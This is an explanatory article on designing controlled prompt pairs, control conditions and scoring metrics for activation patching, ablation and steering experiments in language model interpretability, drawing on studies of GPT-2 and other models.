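# Controlled Prompts and Control Conditions for Causal Tests of Interventions in Language Models

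## What a controlled prompt test measures

A controlled prompt test is an experiment in which a researcher gives a language model a prompt with a known answer, changes something inside the model while it processes the prompt, and measures how much the answer changes. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain how neural networks produce their outputs, use these tests to find out which internal parts a behaviour depends on. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, gives an example of why this matters. A model may refuse a request because of an internal representation of toxicity, or because the request mentions a demographic group that tends to appear in toxic text. The two refusals look identical from outside, but one based on toxicity itself is much more likely to carry over safely to new requests.

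Almost any large change to a model's internals changes its output. If the right answer becomes less likely, the researcher may have found the part that holds the relevant fact, or may only have damaged the model. The researcher needs comparison runs to tell which happened, and most of the skill is in choosing them.

### From a prompt to a probability for every next token

Language models process text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (Dobriban, 2025) gives the example of "encoded", which might be split into "en", "code" and "d". For any prompt, a model computes a raw score, called a logit, for each token in its fixed vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. A token whose logit is 3 points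 higher than another's is therefore about 20 times as probable. After "The Colosseum is in", a model that has learned where the Colosseum is puts a good share of the probability on "Rome". To write longer text, the software picks one token using these probabilities, appends it to the prompt and runs the model again.

Most current language models use the transformer architecture to compute logits from a prompt. The model first converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Within a layer, attention heads carry information from earlier token positions to later ones, and a component called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their results to the vector at that position, and researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model computes the next-token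 logits from the residual stream at the final position.

An activation is the vector the model computes at a given layer and token position. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, has 12 layers and 768 numbers per vector. A five-token prompt therefore produces 60 residual-stream vectors, or about 46,000 numbers, not counting what the heads and MLPs compute inside each layer. An intervention is a deliberate change to some of these numbers during a run.

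### Patching, ablation and steering

Patching replaces an activation in one run with the activation recorded at the same place in another run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the usual procedure. The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves an activation, such as the output of one MLP, then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" and overwrites that MLP's output with the saved one. If "Paris" becomes more likely relative to "Rome" than in an unpatched run, the saved activation carried information about which landmark the sentence names. Repeating the procedure for every layer shows where that information matters. Other papers call the method interchange intervention, causal tracing or resample ablation.

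Ablation removes an activation, or its component along one direction, by replacing it with zero, an average or a value from another input. For example, a researcher can set the MLP's output to zero on the prompt "The Colosseum is in" and check whether the probability of "Rome" falls. When the replacement value comes from another input, ablation and patching are the same operation.

Zeroing an activation is a much less specific intervention than patching it. On the Colosseum prompt, the model's activations reflect that the text is English, that it states a fact about a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Zeroing an activation can make the answer worse if the activation matters for any of these. A patch changes only what differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching from "Il Colosseo è dentro" would locate where the model represents the prompt's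 language, while patching from "The Louvre is in" keeps the language the same and changes the landmark.

Steering changes a model's activation from e to e + λc, where c is a fixed steering vector and λ is a chosen strength. Dobriban describes a common way to obtain c, which is to record activations on pairs of inputs that differ in one concept, subtract one from the other in each pair, and average the differences. If each pair contains a Paris landmark and a Rome landmark, subtracting the Rome activations from the Paris ones gives a vector that should push the answer to "The Colosseum is in" from "Rome" towards "Paris". The strength needs careful tuning because a large enough push in almost any direction will wreck the output.

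### The same prompt, run twice

All of these interventions serve one causal comparison. The researcher runs a prompt once untouched and once with the intervention, and subtracts:

effect on prompt x = output measure with the intervention − output measure without it

The output measure can be the probability of the correct answer or, more often, the logit difference between the correct answer and a competing one. Suppose the probability of "Rome" after "The Colosseum is in" is 0.60 in the untouched run and 0.15 with the steering vector added. The effect is 0.15 − 0.60 = −0.45. Mueller and colleagues define this quantity, the indirect effect, with the subtraction reversed, so readers have to check the sign convention before comparing results across papers.

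In most sciences, researchers cannot make this comparison directly. They cannot see how a patient who took drug A would have responded to drug B at the same moment, so they have to estimate the difference from groups of people. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues observed in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) that experiments on language models don't have this problem, because a researcher can produce the model's output for the same input under any intervention. The weights and the text stay the same, so only the intervention can account for the −0.45.

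That certainty applies to only one prompt. To draw a conclusion about a behaviour, a researcher averages over many prompts of one kind, and the conclusion applies only to prompts of that kind. The test also leaves the meaning of the effect open in two respects.

### What the difference leaves open

The steering vector is hypothesized to encode the city where a landmark stands. The Colosseum prompt alone cannot show that the effect is specific to this information, because a vector that made "Paris" more likely after every prompt, or one that suppressed every place name, would also lower the probability of "Rome".

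The other question is whether any disturbance of that size would have had the same effect. A model's later layers are adapted to the inputs that ordinary text produces, and unusual inputs can make the model behave strangely. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, may have found an example in GPT-2 small, where one attention head helps the model predict which name should end a sentence. When they corrupted the input with large random noise, the head appeared to harm performance on two of their three measures. When they swapped in another name, the anomaly disappeared. They suspect that the noise broke the model's internal mechanisms, but call their evidence tentative.

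Control prompts test whether an intervention's effect is specific. Under the hypothesis, the answer to a positive prompt should change, while the answer to a matched control prompt should stay the same. For the city vector, "The Colosseum is made of" is a reasonable control prompt because it names the same landmark but calls for a material instead of a city. Control interventions test whether the effect comes merely from disturbing the model. They are changes of comparable size that lack the content under test, such as a random vector with the same length as the steering vector. Running both kinds of prompt with both kinds of intervention gives four runs to compare with the untouched model, and the hypothesis predicts the result of each.

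| | Intervention under test: vector from "Rome" to "Paris" | Control intervention: random vector of equal length |
|---|---|---|
| **Positive prompt:** "The Colosseum is in" | The answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris" | The answer stays at "Rome" |
| **Control prompt:** "The Colosseum is made of" | The answer stays at "stone" | The answer stays at "stone" |

A researcher needs both kinds of control because each catches failures that the other misses. A random vector will almost never promote "Paris" everywhere, so a steering vector that does will compare well with it. Only the control prompt reveals the problem, because the probability of "Paris" also rises after "The Colosseum is made of". The random vector is needed when the model gives "Rome" only slightly more probability than "Paris" but strongly favors "stone" on the control prompt. Almost any perturbation might then change the first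 answer without changing the second. The control prompt would show no problem, but the comparison with the random vector would show that the steering vector had no special effect.

The run that combines the random vector with the control prompt checks for general damage to the model, since this combination should not change the output. If "stone" drops sharply in this run, the chosen strength is too high for the model to work normally, and the other three results are hard to interpret.

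### Why the prompt stops just before the answer

Most of these prompts are unfinished sentences whose next token is the answer. One forward pass, meaning one run of the prompt through all the layers, gives the probability of every possible answer, which makes it practical to test hundreds of components.

Reading a token's probability directly from the model's output also removes chance from the measurement. When a model writes text, software usually draws each token at random from the model's probability distribution, so a researcher who judges written answers has to estimate how often each one occurs. With 100 samples, an estimate of a true probability of 0.15 has a standard error of about 0.036, enough to hide a modest effect. The probability read from the output is exact, so a shift from 0.150 to 0.155 is visible.

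The format also lets the researcher choose a rival answer in advance. When the alternative landmark is the Louvre, the rival answer is "Paris", and the researcher can measure a shift from "Rome" to "Paris" separately from a general loss of confidence in "Rome".

Finally, stopping early keeps later words out of the score. Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019) illustrate the risk in *BLiMP*, a large test of grammatical knowledge, with the sentences "The cats are numerous" and "The cats is numerous". A model might give the correct sentence a higher total probability because "are numerous" is a more common phrase than "is numerous", without preferring "are" to "is" after "The cats". Ending the text at "The cats" isolates the choice of verb. In their comparison, the scoring methods gave similar results on average, but one model, Transformer-XL, did much worse on subject-verb agreement when they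 scored whole sentences. Stopping early therefore matters more in a causal test, where the researcher wants to know what changed a particular choice, than in a broad average.

### Where the method comes from

The paired prompt comes from the minimal pair in linguistics. "Pat" and "bat" differ in one sound and mean different things, which shows that English treats "p" and "b" as separate units. Mid-twentieth-century linguists used such pairs to work out the sound systems of unfamiliar languages. In syntax, the two sentences of a minimal pair differ by one change that makes one of them ungrammatical. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, applied the idea to neural networks by cutting Wikipedia sentences just before a verb, as in "The keys to the cabinet", and having a network choose between singular and plural. A network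 they trained for that choice erred in 0.83% of cases, but one trained only to predict the next word did worse than chance on the harder sentences. *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020) reports that Gulordava and colleagues later found high accuracy in next-word predictors across four languages. Warstadt and colleagues then assembled 67 sets of 1,000 minimal pairs, on which GPT-2 chose the acceptable sentence 81.5% of the time and individual people 88.6%. All of this work measured behaviour and did not identify which parts of the network produced it.

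Vig and colleagues used such pairs to study the model's internal components through causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate step. Their case study was gender bias. After "The nurse said that", their example model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised the ratio to 13.1, and they scored the total effect as 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. They then left "nurse" in the prompt and set a single neuron to the value it would have had with "man", a technique now called patching. Over 2,873 prompts, GPT-2 small showed an average total effect of 112.28, against 0.12 for a copy with random weights, a control showing that the bias came from training. Mueller and colleagues credit this paper with popularising causal work on language models, though others had altered activations before.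 *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues, 2021) soon applied the method to subject-verb agreement by swapping singular and plural subjects, and again found effects near zero in models with random weights. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) still uses causal tests to study syntax, rather than classifiers trained on activations, because a classifier can detect information in a component without showing that the component affects the model's behaviour.

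## Writing the prompt pair and choosing the direction of the patch

A patch carries over only what differs between two prompts, so the choice of prompts largely determines what an experiment can find. Researchers name the variable under test, write two prompts that differ only in that variable, and make sure the tokens line up. They then check that the model answers both prompts correctly, and repeat these steps with other names and wordings. Finally, they choose the direction of the patch, because copying activations from the clean prompt into the corrupted one tests something different from the reverse.

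### One variable per pair

Besides the landmark and the language, a researcher can vary which fact completes the prompt "The Colosseum is in". To isolate this variable, Heimersheim and Nanda pair "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of". Patching between these two prompts can locate the components that determine whether the model answers "Rome" or "Italy", but not those that recognise the Colosseum, because they do the same thing in both runs.

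Researchers want most of the model's processing to be the same on both prompts so that it drops out of the comparison. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda describes a model as a collection of separate processes, many of which run on any given prompt. On a sentence about John and Mary, some detect that the text is English, some work out that a name should come next, and some favour "John" because it is the more common name. A close pair holds all of these constant, but this also hides them. Heimersheim and Nanda note that patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" will reveal the components that tell the two politicians apart, but not those that respond to political leaders in general or indicate that the answer should be a country.

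The variable can also be more abstract than a name. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) looks for signs that a model prepares a rhyme before it writes the second line of a couplet. The first line ends in "bliss" in one prompt and "joy" in the other, or in "dark" and "night", so the sound changes while the meaning stays close. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) varies the relation between words. The clean prompt "Hot → Cold, Big → Small, Clean → ?" becomes "House → Cold, Eagle → Small, Clean → ?", which keeps the layout and the final question but no longer contains any antonym pairs.

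### Variants of one sentence

Much of the practical knowledge about prompt pairs comes from one task. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). The sentences were generated from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these sentences, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the other name 99.3% of the time. The mean logit difference was 3.56, and a gap of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable.

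They traced the behaviour to a circuit, a set of components that together carry it out. This circuit has 26 attention heads. Name mover heads copy a name from earlier in the sentence to the output. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) keep the name mover heads from copying the name that occurs twice.

Different changes to the sentence reveal different parts of this process. The table below shows only the names in "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". Most of the variants come from Heimersheim and Nanda, and the one that changes only the position of the indirect object comes from Nanda.

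| Names in the prompt | Right answer | What patching against the original can trace |
|---|---|---|
| John and Mary … John (original) | Mary | |
| John and Alice … John | Alice | Where the model represents the names |
| John and Mary … Mary | John | Which name is the indirect object, and its position |
| Mary and John … Mary | John | Which name is the indirect object, with its position fixed |
| Mary and John … John | Mary | The position of the indirect object, with its name fixed |
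| John and Mary … Alice | None | Whatever depends on a name occurring twice |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | None | Everything that handles the names |

The choice of variant changes which heads a researcher finds. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary" and scored the result by logit difference, patching identified three of the four S-inhibition heads but only one of the three name movers. When they instead kept the second "John" and replaced both names in the first clause with unrelated ones, patching identified all three name movers but no S-inhibition heads. Because each experiment missed part of the circuit, they recommend corrupting different words in turn.

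The variant "Mary and John … John" has the same right answer as the original, "Mary", but it can still test whether a head passes on only the position of the repeated name. That position is second in the variant, and the second name in the original is "Mary". If the head does pass on only position, patching its output from the variant into the original should turn the model away from "Mary" and towards "John", which is the wrong answer to both prompts. This result would be good evidence that the head carries only position.

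*Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) uses this kind of prediction with Gemma-2-27B. One prompt lists cities with the capitals of their countries and ends in "Florence,", so the answer is "Rome". The other lists cities with telephone calling codes and ends in "Oshawa,", a city in Canada, so the answer is Canada's code. Patching one pair of attention heads from the calling-code prompt into the capitals prompt pushed the model towards "Ottawa", which is the answer to neither prompt. The heads must have supplied "Canada", and the rest of the model must have turned the country into its capital. In a larger set of tests that patched from universities and calling codes into cities and capitals, the predicted capital reached the model's top ten answers at least 73% of the time. Without the patch, it usually ranked in the hundreds or thousands. If both prompts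 had asked the same type of question, as in an ordinary pair, the test could not have shown whether the heads carried the country or the answer.

### Keeping the tokens aligned

Most patching experiments copy the activation at one token position into the same position in the other run. If the prompts have different numbers of tokens, the fifth position might hold "is" in one and "in" in the other, and the patch would mix unrelated information. Prompts with the same number of words can still differ in token count, because one landmark's name may split into two tokens and another's into four.

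Wang and colleagues used only names that GPT-2 treats as single tokens. One of Zhang and Nanda's tasks uses prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17", which the model should complete with a number above 45. They kept only years that GPT-2 splits into two two-digit tokens, such as "17" and "45", so that they could change the second token without changing the first.

The same constraint applies in *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), which studies how models recover from four kinds of damaged input: replaced words, misspellings, missing words and inserted distractions. It patches only the first two, because the others change the number of tokens, and it drops any remaining pair whose lengths differ. Its patching results may therefore not extend to missing words. Researchers can avoid the problem by patching only the final position, as in the experiment with Canada,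 because the final token has the same role in both prompts whatever their lengths.

### Replacing a word or adding noise

A researcher can corrupt the first prompt instead of writing a second one, by adding random noise to the embedding of its key word, the vector from which the model starts processing that word. The researcher then restores clean activations a few at a time to see which ones bring back the right answer. Meng and colleagues introduced this method in their 2022 work on factual recall. It is convenient because it doesn't require a second word of matching length.

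Zhang and Nanda compared noise with word replacement in 2023, and their results led to the present preference for replacement. For factual recall, they assembled 145 pairs of prompts of equal length with different answers, and used each prompt in both roles. Their noise had three times the standard deviation of the model's token embeddings. In GPT-2 XL, they restored the outputs of five neighbouring MLP layers at a time, at the last token of the subject. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was hard to see with replacement. When they varied the number of layers restored together, the peak was 2 to 5 times higher with noise than with replacement. A researcher studying the same facts in the same model could therefore have concluded that the middle layers store the fact if they used noise, or that the evidence was weak if they used replacement.

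A higher peak is not necessarily misleading, and Zhang and Nanda do not claim that the noise results are wrong. They found the opposite pattern when GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, added or subtracted: replacing the numbers gave peaks up to four times sharper than noise did. For multiplication, the two methods gave nearly the same results.

Their case against noise depends more on what happens inside the model. Attention weights determine how much a head draws on each earlier token. On 500 clean IOI prompts, the name mover heads gave the right name an average weight of 0.58. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" kept this pattern but swapped the two names' roles. Adding noise to the second "John" instead split the attention almost evenly, with 0.26 on the right name and 0.21 on the other. That split alone is weak evidence against noise, because attention should divide between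 the names if the model lacks information about which one occurred twice.

Zhang and Nanda found stronger evidence by restoring the clean values of the S-inhibition heads, which normally determine where the name movers attend. This brought back the whole logit difference after word replacement (1.04, on a scale where 1 is the clean run), but only 0.49 after noise. The noise had evidently disturbed something else that the name movers depend on, which fits the worry that noise takes the model outside its normal inputs. None of their models had more than 6 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

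Results from noise also depend heavily on its strength, as Heimersheim and Nanda warn. If the noise is slightly weaker than the original level, the model can recover the right answer despite the corruption. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing words where a suitable replacement exists and adding noise otherwise. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) followed this advice in *Ablate and Rescue* when they built matched prompts for a new type of transformer.

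### Checking that the model knows the answers

The Louvre experiment assumes that the model completes "The Louvre is in" with "Paris" without any patching. If it doesn't, the saved activations may contain nothing that favours "Paris", and a patch with no effect is not evidence about where the model keeps such facts. Researchers therefore run both prompts without patching and discard the pairs in which the model answers either one incorrectly. When the corrupted prompt has no right answer, as with three unrelated names, they can check only the clean prompt.

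Papers use different criteria for accepting prompts. For their arithmetic prompts, Zhang and Nanda required the correct number to be the model's top-ranked token. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which studies how models count characters, requires a positive score on the clean prompt and a gap of more than 0.5 between the clean and corrupted scores. A minimum gap is useful because many patching scores are divided by the gap. With a gap of 0.1, a stray change of 0.05 would count as restoring half the behaviour.

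A check of this kind can rule out almost every example. In March 2026, Peng and colleagues tested a model on 21,919 examples from CounterFact, a collection of factual statements, and only 65 (0.3%) passed. The figure is extreme because they used a small model of 781 million parameters, which they had trained themselves, and it seldom ranked the right fact among its top predictions. GPT-2 XL, by contrast, gave the right answer an average probability of 49.0% on Zhang and Nanda's fact pairs. Peng and colleagues measured how far each patch shifted the model's whole distribution over next tokens, rather than using a measure based on correct answers. This let them use prompts that the model got wrong, but their results show where a changed word influences the output, which is not the same as where the model recalls a fact.

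Filtering also biases the sample. The surviving facts are the ones the model reproduces most reliably, and it may process these differently from facts it has only partly learned. A conclusion about "factual recall" then concerns well-learned facts. Filtering also complicates comparisons between models, because a stronger model passes more prompts, including harder ones. If each model is tested on the prompts it passes, a difference in results may come from the prompts. Restricting the comparison to prompts that both models pass removes the difference in prompts but makes the sample smaller and even easier.

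Filtering for correct answers can remove one wording almost entirely. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, gave GPT-2 small 300 IOI prompts in which one person hands another one of eight objects. Earlier work had treated the objects as interchangeable. The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts about "the keys" (93.3%) and on 19 of the 255 about other objects (7.5%). Across five random draws of names and places, the failure rate for the keys ranged from 75.0% to 93.3%. A researcher who kept only correct answers would have 239 prompts left, the share about keys would fall from 15% to about 1%, and the patching results would not reveal the loss.

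Whether those prompts fail depends partly on how a correct answer is defined. Moghadasi and Ghaderi counted an answer as correct only if the first word the model wrote was the right name, which gave an overall accuracy of 79.7%. Wang and colleagues reported 99.3%, but they counted every prompt on which the right name was more likely than the other name, even if some third word was more likely than both. Some of the failed prompts might pass Wang and colleagues' test. A sensible rule is to select prompts using the same comparison that will later score the patch, and to report how many prompts of each wording were tested and how many passed.

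### Varying names and wording

The object in an IOI sentence is irrelevant to the task, but it can determine whether the model succeeds. Results from a prompt pair that used only "the keys" would be very unrepresentative of GPT-2 small. Varying the names, objects and sentence templates guards against this problem, and breaking down the results by each of them shows whether a particular name, object or template is driving the average.

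Running every pair in both directions and averaging the results also removes the error caused by a fixed bias toward one answer. Nanda found that such a bias in GPT-2 small raises the logit of "John" by about 1 relative to "Mary", a third of the total logit difference on his prompts. If the model would favor the indirect object by 3 without this bias, the measured difference will be 2 when "Mary" is right and 4 when "John" is right, for an average of 3.

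The number of pairs matters more than the number of runs on each pair. *Where's the Plan?* used five pairs with 20 runs each. For one 4-billion-parameter model, the largest effect of patching the line's last word was 0.48, with a 95% interval from 0.25 to 0.72. The interval correctly groups the runs by pair, since all 20 runs on a pair share any peculiarity of its two sentences.

How widely to vary the prompts depends on the purpose of the experiment. Heimersheim and Nanda advise narrow variation when researchers are still looking for the relevant components, because a small change makes it clearer what each component responds to. To confirm a finished hypothesis, researchers need prompts that vary everything the proposed circuit is supposed to handle.

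### Clean into corrupted, or corrupted into clean

A researcher can patch in either direction between the two prompts. Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether that activation alone is sufficient to restore the clean answer. Copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the clean activation it replaces is necessary for the clean answer. Researchers call the first direction denoising and the second noising, even when the corrupted prompt contains ordinary words rather than random noise.

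The two tests can disagree because components work together. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a component C that reads from two others, A and B. In an AND circuit, C produces the right answer only if both A and B carry the clean signal, while in an OR circuit either one is enough. The table shows the effect of each patch, omitting B because it behaves exactly like A.

| Patch | Signal from A | Signal from B | AND circuit | OR circuit |
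|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, clean prompt | Clean | Clean | Right | Right |
| None, corrupted prompt | Corrupted | Corrupted | Wrong | Wrong |
| Clean A into corrupted run | Clean | Corrupted | Still wrong | Restored |
| Clean C into corrupted run | Corrupted | Corrupted | Restored | Restored |
| Corrupted A into clean run | Corrupted | Clean | Broken | Still right |
| Corrupted C into clean run | Clean | Clean | Broken | Broken |

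In the AND circuit, patching clean activations into the corrupted run identifies only C, while patching corrupted activations into the clean run identifies all three components. In the OR circuit, the results are reversed. A researcher who patches A in only one direction and sees no effect therefore cannot conclude that A is irrelevant.

Patching C restores the answer in both circuits because C's clean activation was computed from the clean outputs of A and B, so it already includes their effects. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together. If the corrupted prompt is two random words, patching the neuron restores "Prize", but patching the head does not, because "Peace" is still missing. A researcher might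 mistakenly conclude that the neuron performs the entire task.

A corrupted prompt closer to the original avoids this mistake. If only "Nobel" changes and "Peace" stays, restoring the head is enough because the other half of the combination is already present. Prompt pairs with small differences therefore make the sufficiency test more sensitive and the necessity test less likely to flag every component that processes the prompt.

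*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score responses, builds the same distinction into its tools and patches corrupted activations into the clean run by default. For some pairs, however, the two directions differ only in which prompt is labelled clean. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) uses 160 pairs in which one prompt leads to a short-term answer and the other to a long-term one. It patches clean into corrupted twice, with each prompt serving once as the clean one. Copying the short-term activation into the long-term run tests sufficiency for the short-term answer and necessity for the long-term answer, so the two rounds cover both directions. The distinction matters more when the corrupted prompt does not call for the behaviour at all, as with "Alice and Bob … Charlie", where the model has no indirect object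 to identify.

General damage also affects the two tests differently. When a corrupted activation ruins the clean answer, the component may have been necessary, or the patch may have disrupted something unrelated. A patch is less likely to restore a specific right answer by accident, so Nanda considers sufficiency the stronger evidence. He also warns that symmetrical pairs can make damage look like recovery. If the logit difference is −3 on the corrupted prompt and +3 on the clean one, a patch that removes the model's preference entirely produces 0, which looks like 50% recovery.

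### Backup components

Some components of real models behave much like the OR circuit. Wang and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 small that normally contribute little to the IOI task but began copying the right name when they disabled the regular name movers. These backup name movers make the heads they replace look less important than they are.

Suppose a name mover head adds 2 points to the logit difference, and a backup head partly replaces it when it is disabled. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study of such self-repair in which the backup made up about 70% of the loss. At that rate, disabling the name mover would lower the logit difference by only 0.6, because the backup would supply the other 1.4. Disabling the backup alone would change nothing, because it is idle while the name mover works. Disabling both would lower the logit difference by the full 2 points. A joint effect much larger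 than the sum of the separate effects is a sign of redundancy, and researchers can find it only by patching components in groups.

Nanda distinguishes this arrangement from a simpler one in which two components supply the same information at the same time and neither reacts to the other. Patching handles the simpler case well because restoring either component restores the answer. Backups are harder because the later component changes its behaviour in response to the patch, and whether it does so can depend on the activation patched in. One likely cause is dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. Nanda notes that most newer language models are trained without dropout but still seem to have some redundancy, though less of it. His evidence is anecdotal.

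The model that Peng and colleagues studied has four parallel residual streams where an ordinary transformer has one, so they could test directly whether streams are redundant. They set two streams to zero, restored one, and measured how much of the disturbance to the next-token probabilities disappeared, using KL divergence. For streams 0 and 2, restoring stream 0 removed 81% of the divergence and restoring stream 2 removed 75%. They take this as a sign that the two streams duplicate each other. The evidence is less clear than these percentages suggest, because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small disturbance, so halving the disturbance would remove about 75% of the divergence. Two streams that each contributed half of the effect could therefore produce similar figures.

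To confirm a whole proposed circuit, researchers reverse the necessity test and disable every component outside it. If the behaviour survives, the circuit is enough to produce it. Wang and colleagues did this for IOI by replacing the activations of all heads outside the circuit with averages. They took the averages from sentences with three unrelated names, because averages over ordinary IOI sentences would still have contained the information that one name occurs twice. They also tested whether the circuit was complete, that is, whether it included every component the model uses for the task. Completeness is hard to establish because some backup components become active only after others fail. The 26-head circuit did not pass the hardest of the completeness tests.

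## Ending the prompt before a one-token answer and scoring it

Each run of a patching experiment produces tens of thousands of logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. To turn them into a result, the researcher has to make sure that the next token is the answer, choose an alternative token to compare it with, and pick a formula for the comparison. A poor choice can make a harmful patch look like a partial success.

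### Making the answer the next token

Most tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, attach a space to the word after it. The answer to "The Colosseum is in" is therefore " Rome" with a leading space, which is a different token from "Rome" and has its own logit. A space left at the end of the prompt usually becomes a separate token, and the model then has to continue with "Rome" without the space, a sequence that is rare in its training data. Prompts should normally end on a word, and the researcher should look up the answer token that includes the leading space.

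Numbers can be an exception to this rule. *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade as Depth Specialization* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a maths solution ending in "The answer is 9", where the tokenizer makes the space before the 9 a separate token. A prompt that stopped at "is" would test whether the model predicts a space, so the prompt should include the space. Printing the ten most probable next tokens on a few clean prompts reveals both mistakes.

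Models trained for conversation may also begin with "The" or "Sure" instead of the answer. Ending the prompt with a cue such as "Answer:" makes an immediate answer more likely, but it also changes the activations at the final position, where many interventions take place.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, measured that change. They trained linear classifiers to separate true statements from false ones using the activation at the prompt's final token, and they call a classifier's weight vector a truth direction. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they compared bare statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France.", with prompts that put "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it. For simple facts, the two formats gave almost perpendicular truth directions.

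Because one prompt ended in a full stop and the other in a colon, they reran the second with "Answer." in place of "Answer:". The direction barely changed on any of their nine sets of 1,000 to 2,000 statements. When they dropped the word "Answer" and kept the opening question, the direction was close to the one for the bare statement. The cue word evidently mattered much more than the punctuation. Even a nonsense opening, "Green table running bright.", shifted the direction when the prompt ended in "Answer:", though less than a real question did.

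Poulis and colleagues plotted these similarities but did not state their values. They also did not change any activations, so they did not test whether an intervention built from prompts with one ending fails on prompts with another. Their result is still a good reason to compute a steering vector from prompts that end the same way as the test prompts.

### Answers of several tokens, and questions with several answers

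The easiest solution is to use only single-token answers. Failing that, the researcher can compare the first tokens of the two answers, provided they differ. If a tokenizer splits numbers into digits, for example, 37 and 39 both begin with "3", so the logit difference at that position is always zero.

*Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), a study of how models that accept images read values from bar charts, scores the whole answer instead. It appends each candidate answer to the prompt and adds up the log probabilities of the answer's tokens, each given the tokens before it. In this method, called teacher forcing, the model receives the earlier answer tokens whether or not it would have written them. The gap between the two answers' totals replaces the logit difference.

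Summing the log probabilities of an answer's tokens favours short answers, since an extra token can only lower the total. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) therefore divides the total by the number of tokens. However, averaging favours answers with predictable endings. Suppose a tokenizer splits "Ottawa" in two, with a log probability of −2.0 for the first part and nearly 0 for the second, because little else could follow. The total is about −2.0, but the average is about −1.0. In patching, the total is usually better because the researcher scores the same two answers in every run, so their lengths never change.

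Other questions have many right answers. A war that began in 1745 can end in any later year, so a patch that moves probability from "46" to "80" doesn't make the answer worse, but it would lower a score based on "46" alone. *Beyond Patching* (2026) adds up the probabilities of all the valid years and subtracts the total for the invalid ones.

### Choosing the rival

When the two prompts have different answers, the natural choice is to compare the correct answer with the corrupted prompt's answer, such as "Paris" with "Rome". Tasks with many plausible answers need a different comparison. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) studies models that rate their confidence using ten phrases, such as "Highly likely". Its score is the logit of the original rating minus the mean logit of the other nine. This measures how strongly the model favors its original rating, but it is poor at detecting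 a switch to one particular alternative. If a patch raises the logit of a single alternative by 4.5, the mean rises by only 0.5.

In one of their checks, Li and colleagues subtract the logit of the strongest competing token from that of the right answer, so the score is positive only when the right answer ranks first. However, the strongest competitor might be " Paris" in one run and " the" in the next, and then the change in score no longer measures a preference between two cities. A fixed competitor is better for testing a hypothesis about one piece of information.

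### Balancing which label is correct

In yes/no and multiple-choice questions, the rival is the other label, and models often favour one label whatever the question. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) tested several models on 80 questions about invented worlds where the evidence contradicts common sense, such as one where smoking prevents lung cancer. "Yes" was right for 47.5% of them. DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat answered "Yes" to all 80, so it scored 47.5%, but it would have scored 100% if "Yes" had always been right.

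The same imbalance can make an intervention look more effective than it is. A patch that only pushes the model towards "Yes" will seem to restore its reasoning if "Yes" is the right answer on every test item. With equal numbers of each label, the push helps on half the items and hurts on the other half, and reporting results separately for each label shows this pattern.

In *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026) have models classify a speaker as cognitively healthy or impaired from audio or text of the speaker describing a picture, with the options labelled A and B. They run every item twice, swapping the options the second time, and average the two scores. This cancels a fixed preference for one letter, just as running name pairs in both directions cancels GPT-2 small's bias towards "John". The cancellation is exact only if the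 preference is equally strong in both orders.

### Five scores and their blind spots

The table uses z for a token's logit, P for its probability and ln for the natural logarithm.

| Score | Definition for "Rome" | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | z(Rome) − z(Paris) | Probability moving from both answers to other tokens |
| Log probability | ln P(Rome), which equals z(Rome) minus the log of the sum of e^z over all tokens | Which tokens gained when "Rome" lost |
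| Probability | P(Rome) | Changes close to 0 or 1 |
| Rank | Place of "Rome" when all tokens are sorted by logit | The size of its lead or deficit |
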